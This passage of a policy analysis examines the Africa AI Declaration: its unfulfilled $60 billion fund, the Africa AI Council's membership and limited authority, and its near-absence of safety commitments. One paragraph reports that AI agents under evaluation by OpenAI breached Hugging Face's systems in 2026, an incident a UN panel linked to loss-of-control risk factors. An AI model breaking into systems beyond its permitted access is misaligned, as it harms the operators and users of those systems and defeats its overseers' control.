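Neither Onyeagoro nor UNDP mentions the Kigali fund, so there is no basis for treating AI 10 Billion as its first instalment. The same is true of the East African Community's planned Regional AI Technologies Fund. iAfrica reports that the bloc adopted a declaration on the regional fund in Kigali, but that declaration is not the one ministers signed in April 2025.

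Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the AfDB, proposed another fund in November 2026. It would have $10 billion and anchor a wider $50 billion plan, according to Whitehead (2026), in *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*. He probably would not have proposed it if the $60 billion fund were about to open.

Supporters of the Declaration might one day add such schemes together and announce that Africa had reached $60 billion. That would be good news for African AI, but it wouldn't fulfil the commitment, because a fair-minded reader would expect "a $60 billion Africa AI Fund" to be one institution with investment rules and published accounts.

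### How the Council came into being

The Africa AI Council has fared better than the fund, though it arrived late. Smart Africa announced it in February 2025, two months before the Kigali summit, and planned to introduce all 15 members there, according to ITWeb Africa's *Smart Africa unveils the Africa AI Council*. CIO Africa's *Africa AI Council launches to drive continent's AI innovation* described the Council as established before Smart Africa had presented any members. Qhala and C4IR Rwanda were to help set up the secretariat, and the Gates Foundation had given Qhala start-up money for work on the Council's strategic plan. The signatories were therefore endorsing a body that already had a sponsor and some funding.

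The Council's members were not named at the summit, and on 10 April Etyang still described the Council's establishment as a future event. Smart Africa's steering committee had asked for an operating plan by the alliance's next Transform Africa Summit, which was due in Kigali in July, according to CIO Africa's *Smart Africa Endorses Africa AI Council*. A photograph published with Sugira's *One year later, Africa’s AI drive shifts toward execution* shows that the leaders instead met for that summit in Conakry, Guinea, in November. The change of date probably explains part of the delay.

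Smart Africa used the extra months to invite applications. iAfrica (2025) gave the closing date as 12 September and described the Council as an "advisory body" with six working groups, on infrastructure, talent, data, market, investment and governance. These match the first six headings of the Declaration's commitments. More than 400 people of 57 nationalities applied, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), a promotional article giving Smart Africa's own account. Smart Africa, the AU Commission and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) ran the selection. Smart Africa's board formally established the Council in November 2025, seven months after the Declaration.

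### Who sits on it and whom it answers to

| Group | Members |
|---|---|
| Ministers responsible for digital affairs (7) | Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe |
| Company executives (4) | Karim Beguir (InstaDeep), Akua Gyekye (Microsoft), Alex Okosi (Google), Yasser Shaker (Orange) |
| Research and languages (2) | Chenai Chair (Masakhane African Languages Hub), Vukosi Marivate (University of Pretoria) |
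| Philanthropy (1) | Paulin Basinga (Gates Foundation) |
| Media (1) | Walid Naffati (Tunisie Haut Débit) |

The Council's mandate is to provide "strategic, actionable recommendations". It can't make rules or spend a government's money. The Declaration places it under Smart Africa's steering committee, which the AU Commission and the ITU co-chair. Above that committee is Smart Africa's board. President Kagame chairs the board, which includes 42 African heads of state by allAfrica's count, so at least ten of the 52 signatory states have no leader on it.

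In mid-January 2026, News Ghana wrote that the Council's "exact structure and authority remain unclear". The point about structure was out of date, as Smart Africa had named all 15 members two months earlier. News Ghana also described the Council as meant to oversee the $60 billion fund, which was wrong, or at least premature, because the signatories did not connect the two in the Declaration.

The complaint about authority is stronger. The Council's role is to advise, and Smart Africa's announcement does not specify how long members serve, who funds the work or whether governments must respond to recommendations. The Council also did not hold its first meeting until 24 January, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Zerrouki appointed member of Africa AI Council* (2026).

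### Companies that advise their customers

All four company members work for businesses with foreign owners. Google and Microsoft are American, and Orange is French. InstaDeep began in Tunis, but the German company BioNTech bought it in 2023. Google and Microsoft could have a conflict of interest, because they sell cloud services that African governments might buy less of if "Africa-first" purchasing and sovereign compute worked as intended. If the infrastructure group wanted to recommend that health ministries keep their records only in African-owned data centres, the Google and Microsoft members would have to consider advice that could lose their employers contracts.

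The Gates Foundation doesn't sell cloud services, but it paid for some of the Council's planning and funds projects that the Council may later assess. One of these is the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub. Paula Ingabire, the minister who signed the agreement for the hub, is also a Council member.

In an interview for AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), Okolo calls large technology companies' influence on AI policy outside the rich world "concerning" and says that someone from these companies is always at the policy meetings she attends. An article in the Pan African Review urges African governments to protect AI regulators from corporate influence through public funding, transparent appointments and conflict-of-interest safeguards. It also calls for companies to disclose their lobbying.

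Without company executives, the council would lack useful expertise. Ministers deciding where to put a data centre need advice from someone who knows what one costs to run, and Orange operates networks in many of the countries concerned. Executives hold only four of the 15 seats, and the council can only advise. Excluding Google would not keep it away from African governments, since the AU Commission signed its own AI partnership with the company in early 2026, covering public administration, education and climate programmes. Google's seat on the council is at least public, which makes its involvement easier to monitor than if it met officials privately.

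The membership is defensible if members declare their interests, recuse themselves from matters where their employer could benefit, and publish their advice. Smart Africa's announcement mentions none of these safeguards.

### What the Council has produced

The Council first met in person at the Barcelona mobile-industry trade show in early March 2026. In *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council’s First In-Person Meeting*, Wolfenden (2026) reports that Didier Nkurikiyimfura, Smart Africa's director of emerging technologies, spoke afterwards of progress on coordinated policy, training and partnerships. Wolfenden does not name a decision or a document. The Council's job is to make recommendations, but it does not appear to have published any by early December, though working groups may have unpublished drafts.

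One early proposal for its agenda came from Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, who wanted the Council to convene a temporary working group on AI safety. None of the six groups has safety as its subject, although the one on governance covers standards and ethics. (The Africa Public Interest AI Council, which Njaaga, in *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*, describes, is a separate body.)

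On 1 December 2026, Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance, its partner on data policy for six years, launched the AI Leaders Collective to help the working groups. According to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026), a working group submits one question from its priorities, and officials, researchers and companies from Africa and elsewhere spend a short "sprint" comparing what has worked and what has failed. The data group might ask, for instance, how two health ministries can exchange records without breaking either country's privacy law.

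Narrow questions like these suit an advisory body. Africapreneurs expects the results to be easier to track than broad declarations, but that depends on someone publishing them. The partners have not said when the first sprints will take place or how they will choose participants.

### Whether the African Union has taken it up

The AU signed the Declaration, and its Commission helped choose the Council's members, but the Declaration is less visible in the AU's own work. In May 2025, six weeks after the Kigali summit, the Commission held a policy dialogue on AI in Addis Ababa with the Ethiopian government and the Institute for Security Studies, a think tank. Participants came from more than 40 countries.

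The African Union's press release *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority as High-Level Dialogue Calls for Investment* (2025) presents the high-level dialogue as building on the Continental AI Strategy and does not mention the Declaration, the fund or the Council. The closing communiqué, as the release summarises it, covers much of the same ground as the Declaration, including computing, data sets, skills and research. Lerato Mataboge, the AU commissioner for infrastructure and energy, listed a funding gap, which the $60 billion was supposed to fill, among Africa's main obstacles. AU officials may prefer to cite the strategy because their own Executive Council endorsed it, whereas the Declaration came out of a summit that Rwanda hosted.

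The Assembly of heads of state, the AU's highest body, met in February 2026. The African Union's *Decisions, Declarations and Resolutions* (2026) includes a decision on health financing that shows how the Assembly can follow up a political commitment. In it, the Assembly urges every member state to hold a national dialogue on health financing at least once every three years, and directs the Commission to finish a progress tracker in time for a ministerial-level meeting in 2026. Kagame also leads the AU's work on health financing. The Kigali signatories did not set up a tracker or a schedule for themselves.

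An online bulletin, 1906reblabs (2026), describes Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as the AU's "Champion for AI", endorsed in February 2026. If that is right, the AU's political lead on AI is not the president who chairs the board above the Council. Abiy's appointment would show that the AU takes AI seriously, but it would not be evidence that any AU organ had adopted the Declaration or agreed to monitor whether states keep to it.

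## Safety, ethics, inclusion and national rules

The Declaration's English text, as reproduced by AI Expo Africa, does not contain the word "safety". It uses "safe" once, in the sentence on the $60 billion fund, to describe the AI economy the signatories hope to create, not any AI system. It uses other terms to refer to harm and risk, mostly in passing.

| Wording | Where | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
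| "risks, and challenges" | Preamble | Nothing, since the signatories only acknowledge them |
| "Safeguards must be implemented to prevent harm" | Guiding principles (2.1) | Safeguards of an unspecified kind |
| "ethical, trustworthy, and inclusive AI adoption" | Objectives (2.2) | For Africa to become a "global leader" in it |
| "benefits and risks of AI" | Talent (3.1) | Public awareness training |
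| "risks, opportunities, and socio-economic impact" | Talent (3.1) | Research, which a scientific panel would promote |
| "safe, inclusive, and competitive" | Investment (3.5) | An African AI economy that fits this description |

The sentence on safeguards is the closest the Declaration comes to a general duty to prevent harm. It uses the strong word "must" but doesn't specify who must act, so the duty could fall on ministries, companies or both. The safeguards cover values such as privacy, transparency and the environment, as well as "explainability", which means that people can find out why a system produced a particular result.

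Later commitments in the Declaration cover some of these principles. Data-governance mechanisms cover privacy, and a "minimal carbon footprint" for computing covers the environment. No commitment covers transparency or explainability, so if a bank's software turned down a farmer's loan application, the farmer could not point to a commitment that the bank should explain why.

The signatories did not promise to test AI models before hospitals or police forces use them, to report incidents or to limit any use of AI. The declaration does not mention military AI or people losing control of advanced systems. Its regulatory sandboxes come closest to testing, but companies usually enter a sandbox by choice, so a company with a dangerous product could stay out.

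### The contrast with Bletchley

Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had already endorsed a very different text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They were the only African states among the 28 countries that endorsed it, along with the European Union. It came out of the first of the three summits mentioned in the Kigali preamble, and it contains the noun "safety" a dozen times.

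The governments at Bletchley worried most about "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best at the time. People might misuse such a model, for example in cyberattacks or biotechnology, or it might behave in ways its developers did not intend. Either could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The governments said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and resolved to support an international network of safety research.

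The Africa Declaration names no main danger, but its promises about what to build suggest the ministers feared that Africans would end up renting AI from foreign companies that had trained it partly on African data. The text overlaps a little with the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments said they wanted to bridge the "digital divide" and welcomed help for developing countries, but committed no money to it.

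The difference comes partly from what each group of governments could control. The United States, Britain and China, which were all at Bletchley, have companies that build frontier models, and the Kigali signatories do not. Rwanda can't order a Californian company to test a model, but it can refuse to buy one without seeing the test results. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, argued at a February 2026 roundtable that a large AI company understands "market pressure, not necessarily regulatory pressure", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026). The Kigali signatories did make a commitment on government purchasing, but it favours African suppliers and has no safety condition, which they could easily have added.

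### Neglect or priorities

Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) write in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* that the Kigali text "mentioned little with regard to AI safety". Their best evidence is the contrast with the Continental AI Strategy, which the AU had endorsed nine months earlier. The strategy calls for technical standards to make AI systems safe and secure, rules for "advanced and complex" systems, an annual conference on AI safety and security, and an expert group on peace and security.

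The signatories aligned themselves with that strategy, which contains suitable language on safety, but they mostly left safety out of the Declaration. They may have seen no need to repeat the language, though they repeated much else from earlier documents. Partnership on AI writes that the Declaration "pools together several different components" of those documents.

A more sympathetic reading is that they put exclusion and dependence first because those were the nearer risks. At the opening session, Kagame said that Africa "must not be just a market for AI but an active player" (Ochieng, 2025, *Key takeaways from the Global AI Summit on Africa*). Thigo made a fuller case at the roundtable. He described the extraction of African data by AI systems that concentrate the value elsewhere as "digital neocolonialism". He scoffed at the chances of an AI "pressing a nuclear button in Africa" and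 wanted Africans to redefine existential risk around threats to democracy and social harmony. He said a few scientists should still study models that go rogue.

However, Thigo's description of his own colleagues supports the charge of neglect. He said that many people in government think AI is just ChatGPT, and that when it comes to safety, "they're not even thinking about it".

The signatories had good reasons to put exclusion first, but those reasons don't explain why they also left out more immediate harms. Jonathan Shock, a mathematician at the University of Cape Town who spoke alongside Thigo, was most worried about disinformation at elections. It often targets female politicians, and one person can now run a disinformation campaign with AI agents.

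Segun and colleagues also describe altered audio clips that spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election, and fraudsters in Ghana who use deepfakes to impersonate relatives and ask for mobile money. Ugandan police say facial-recognition cameras helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists fear that the government will use the cameras against its opponents. None of these examples requires an AI system to escape human control. If the ministers had ranked risks by how immediate they were, the declaration should have mentioned elections or fraud.

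Loss of control also looks less remote than it did when Thigo spoke. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models. A UN scientific panel found that key risk factors for losing control of AI were present together in that incident, according to UNECA's *Key risk factors for AI loss of control came together* (2026). African developers who download models from Hugging Face also rely on its security, so an accident at an American laboratory could affect them without any decision by an African government.

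### National rules (3.6)

The declaration's governance commitments support national AI rules but do not create any. The signatories back a continent-wide platform for sharing knowledge and national policies "aligned with" the Continental AI Strategy, and they promise to promote regional cooperation.

Alignment is meant to keep 52 countries from writing incompatible rules. Suppose Ghana required a clinical trial for software that reads X-rays, while Senegal required only a security audit. A company selling in both countries would have to meet two different requirements. A shared strategy could encourage both countries to adopt the same requirements, but it couldn't oblige them to.

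The strategy is also weak where national rules most need help. In late October 2026, regulators, judges, members of parliament and activists spent five days assessing it at the African School on Internet Governance in Accra. *Voices from AfriSIG 2026* (2026), one participant's account published by APC, a network of digital-rights groups, praises the strategy's strong commitments on human rights and inclusion but finds few mechanisms to make them "binding, funded or enforceable". A government could fully align its policy with the strategy without giving its citizens any right that a court would uphold.

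Nineteen African countries had national AI strategies in 2025, according to *WS #214 AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape*, Digital Watch's summary of a session at the UN's Internet Governance Forum. Three AU members did not sign the Declaration, so between 16 and 19 of the 52 signatories, or about a third, had a strategy then. The number has probably risen since.

Thigo complained in February 2026 that the continent had strategies but not necessarily policies. He was exaggerating slightly, because Rwanda already had a national AI policy. Legislation specifically on AI was further behind, but Segun and colleagues point out that many countries have older laws to build on. They count 36 with data-protection laws and 39 with laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime. Cloning a voice to steal money, for example, is fraud even without an AI law.

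The knowledge-sharing platform is meant to spread good practice, "including policy toolkits and AI regulatory sandboxes". This probably means sharing lessons from sandboxes, since the signatories promise an actual sandbox under the market commitments. It is unclear whether anyone has begun to build the platform. Smart Africa's new AI Leaders Collective has a similar purpose, but Africapreneurs does not present it as this platform. The Africa-Asia AI Policymaker Network also brings officials together to share experience, according to the *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) of the Global Center on AI Governance, the research organisation that runs the network's secretariat. Its only African members are Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa and Uganda.

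The signatories also want "robust frameworks for cross-border data flows". A clinic in Togo that sends scans to a server in Cape Town exports its patients' personal data, and data-protection laws often allow this only if the destination protects the data well enough. Two governments could agree to accept each other's protections so that the clinic wouldn't need to seek permission each time. Although sovereignty is their first principle, the signatories did not specify whether data should move as freely to Europe or the United States as it does between African countries.

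### The African AI Scientific Panel

In the declaration's section on talent, the signatories endorsed an African AI Scientific Panel. It is to consist of AI experts from Africa and the diaspora and provide "a knowledge base for policymakers, researchers, and practitioners". Its main task is to "advocate for" research on AI's risks, opportunities and effects in Africa, which is odd because a scientific body would normally carry out research or assess it. The declaration does not specify the panel's size, host or method of appointment, or require it to publish. Twenty months later, there is no sign that anyone has formed it.

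The United Nations has moved faster with a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The panel investigated the Hugging Face breach and published its assessment as its first thematic brief about a year later. iAfrikan's *The quiet rise of African intelligence* reports that eight Africans sit on the panel. Chinasa Okolo, who now works on AI policy at the UN and read nearly every application, told the roundtable that she had expected about four or five.

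Some African researchers already want the UN panel to provide regional evidence. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input* asks for region-by-region assessments of how people use AI, what they think of it and how well it is tested, and suggests that the UN panel lead the work. The Kigali signatories had a similar job in mind for their own panel.

Even without a data centre, a small African panel could start recording the harms AI causes. Regulators can't easily write rules about harms that nobody has recorded. Okolo said that when she searches AI incident databases for "Africa", the results revert to "African American". She knew of disputes over AI-graded exams in Nigeria and South Africa only because such stories reach her on social media.

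### The African AI safety agenda

Segun and colleagues' paper is the most detailed attempt so far to fill the gap in the Kigali text. Its 25 contributors include a researcher at Qhala, one of the organisations that helped prepare the Declaration. The contributors define AI safety broadly, as a field concerned with significant threats to people and the environment, and sort the risks into malicious use, malfunction and wider effects on society.

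This definition suits a continent where AI may put call-centre workers out of work long before anyone trains a frontier model there. It also covers matters that have little to do with AI, such as the Nigerian government's request for access to Twitter's systems so that it could delete posts. An institute responsible for electronic waste, election fraud and unreliable medical software might struggle to decide what to do first.

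The paper's main figures come from the Global Center on AI Governance's first Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers 138 countries. Its researchers looked for government frameworks, government actions and work by non-state groups in 19 areas. Africa had the lowest average score of any region for "Safety, Accuracy and Reliability". The researchers found at least one of the three kinds of activity in 11 (26.8%) of the 41 African countries in the index, and all three only in Kenya.

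The scores measure how much governments and others are doing about safety, not how safe the AI in a country is. The researchers also accepted weak evidence, such as a passage in Kenya's digital master plan that called for a future AI plan to ensure safe systems. They collected their data between November 2021 and November 2023, before the Continental AI Strategy or the Declaration existed, so the index is a baseline and can't show whether the Declaration has changed anything. The center began gathering evidence for a second edition in September 2025. That edition was due in July 2026 and is better able to show any change.

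Segun and colleagues propose five measures:

- policy that puts the human rights of the most vulnerable people first
- an African AI Safety Institute
- public education about AI
- an early-warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in at least 25 African languages
- a yearly AU forum on AI safety and security

Only public education has a clear counterpart in the Declaration. The institute is the most ambitious of the five. It would test models that Africans develop, study risks in the region and advise governments. It would also seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models from abroad, which means running thousands of test questions through a model and checking its answers. The Kigali signatories promised better access to computing, which would help with safety, though they never made that connection. Access to the models themselves, which Thigo wanted for African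 scientists, would also help. He said Kenyans often ask ChatGPT for emotional advice, although it doesn't understand their context.

The paper has already led to the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which is smaller than an institute. The Global Center on AI Governance and the University of Cape Town set up the hub with a multi-year grant from Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's foreign ministry. Shock and Rachel Adams, the center's chief executive, co-lead it. In one of its first projects, the hub is working with community organisations to build a register of the harms AI causes to women and girls.

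The centre also helped found the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, a group of fifteen organisations that launched at India's AI summit in February 2026. These are gains for a field with very few staff. But the hub is a research project with foreign funding, and no African government has to give it access to a system or act on its findings.

### Who counts as included

Forms of the word "inclusive" appear six times in the Declaration. The signatories want AI to benefit "all African communities", but they single out very few groups. They name young people as learners and the diaspora as a source of experts. They do not mention women, languages or people with disabilities.

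The Declaration names some groups, which makes it less convincing to argue that "all African communities" covers everybody and that any list would leave someone out. With such general wording, a ministry could also run all its AI courses in English, in rooms that wheelchair users can't enter, and still report that it had kept its promises on education.

These omissions have practical consequences. Segun and colleagues describe fake sexual images that drive women out of public life, and automation that puts women's jobs at particular risk. In its submission to the UN, the center warns that frontier models could displace indigenous knowledge because they include too little material from African languages and cultures. The participant in Accra, who played a disability advocate in a negotiating exercise, asked what inclusion would mean for a deaf child using an educational app. An official could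 answer this by requiring captions or sign language when the school buys the app.

The Africa Public Interest AI Council, which is separate from the Africa AI Council, addresses several of these gaps. The press reported its launch in October 2026. According to Njaaga, it will advise governments on public participation, local languages, data ownership and AI's risks to democracy. Whitehead's *New Continental Council to Scrutinise AI’s Impact on Democracy in Africa* (2026) adds that the council will examine how AI policies affect cultural representation. The council's members include the Kenyan investigative journalist John-Allan Namu.

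Public participation is useful partly because the people who use a system can notice its failures before officials do. A fisherman who speaks only Wolof will find out that a government chatbot can't understand him long before an official in the capital does. Participation also matters because governments sometimes cause the harm themselves, for example by using facial recognition against protesters, and they are unlikely to raise such cases on their own.

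Consulting the public will be hard where few people know what AI is. The Global Center on AI Governance added questions on AI to a national survey in South Africa, with 3,095 interviews. Nearly three-quarters of respondents knew very little about AI, the center's Mark Gaffley told the roundtable. Governments would have to ask about things people recognise, such as a rejected loan or a faked recording of a candidate. The new council will have an early chance to try this during Kenya's 2027 election.
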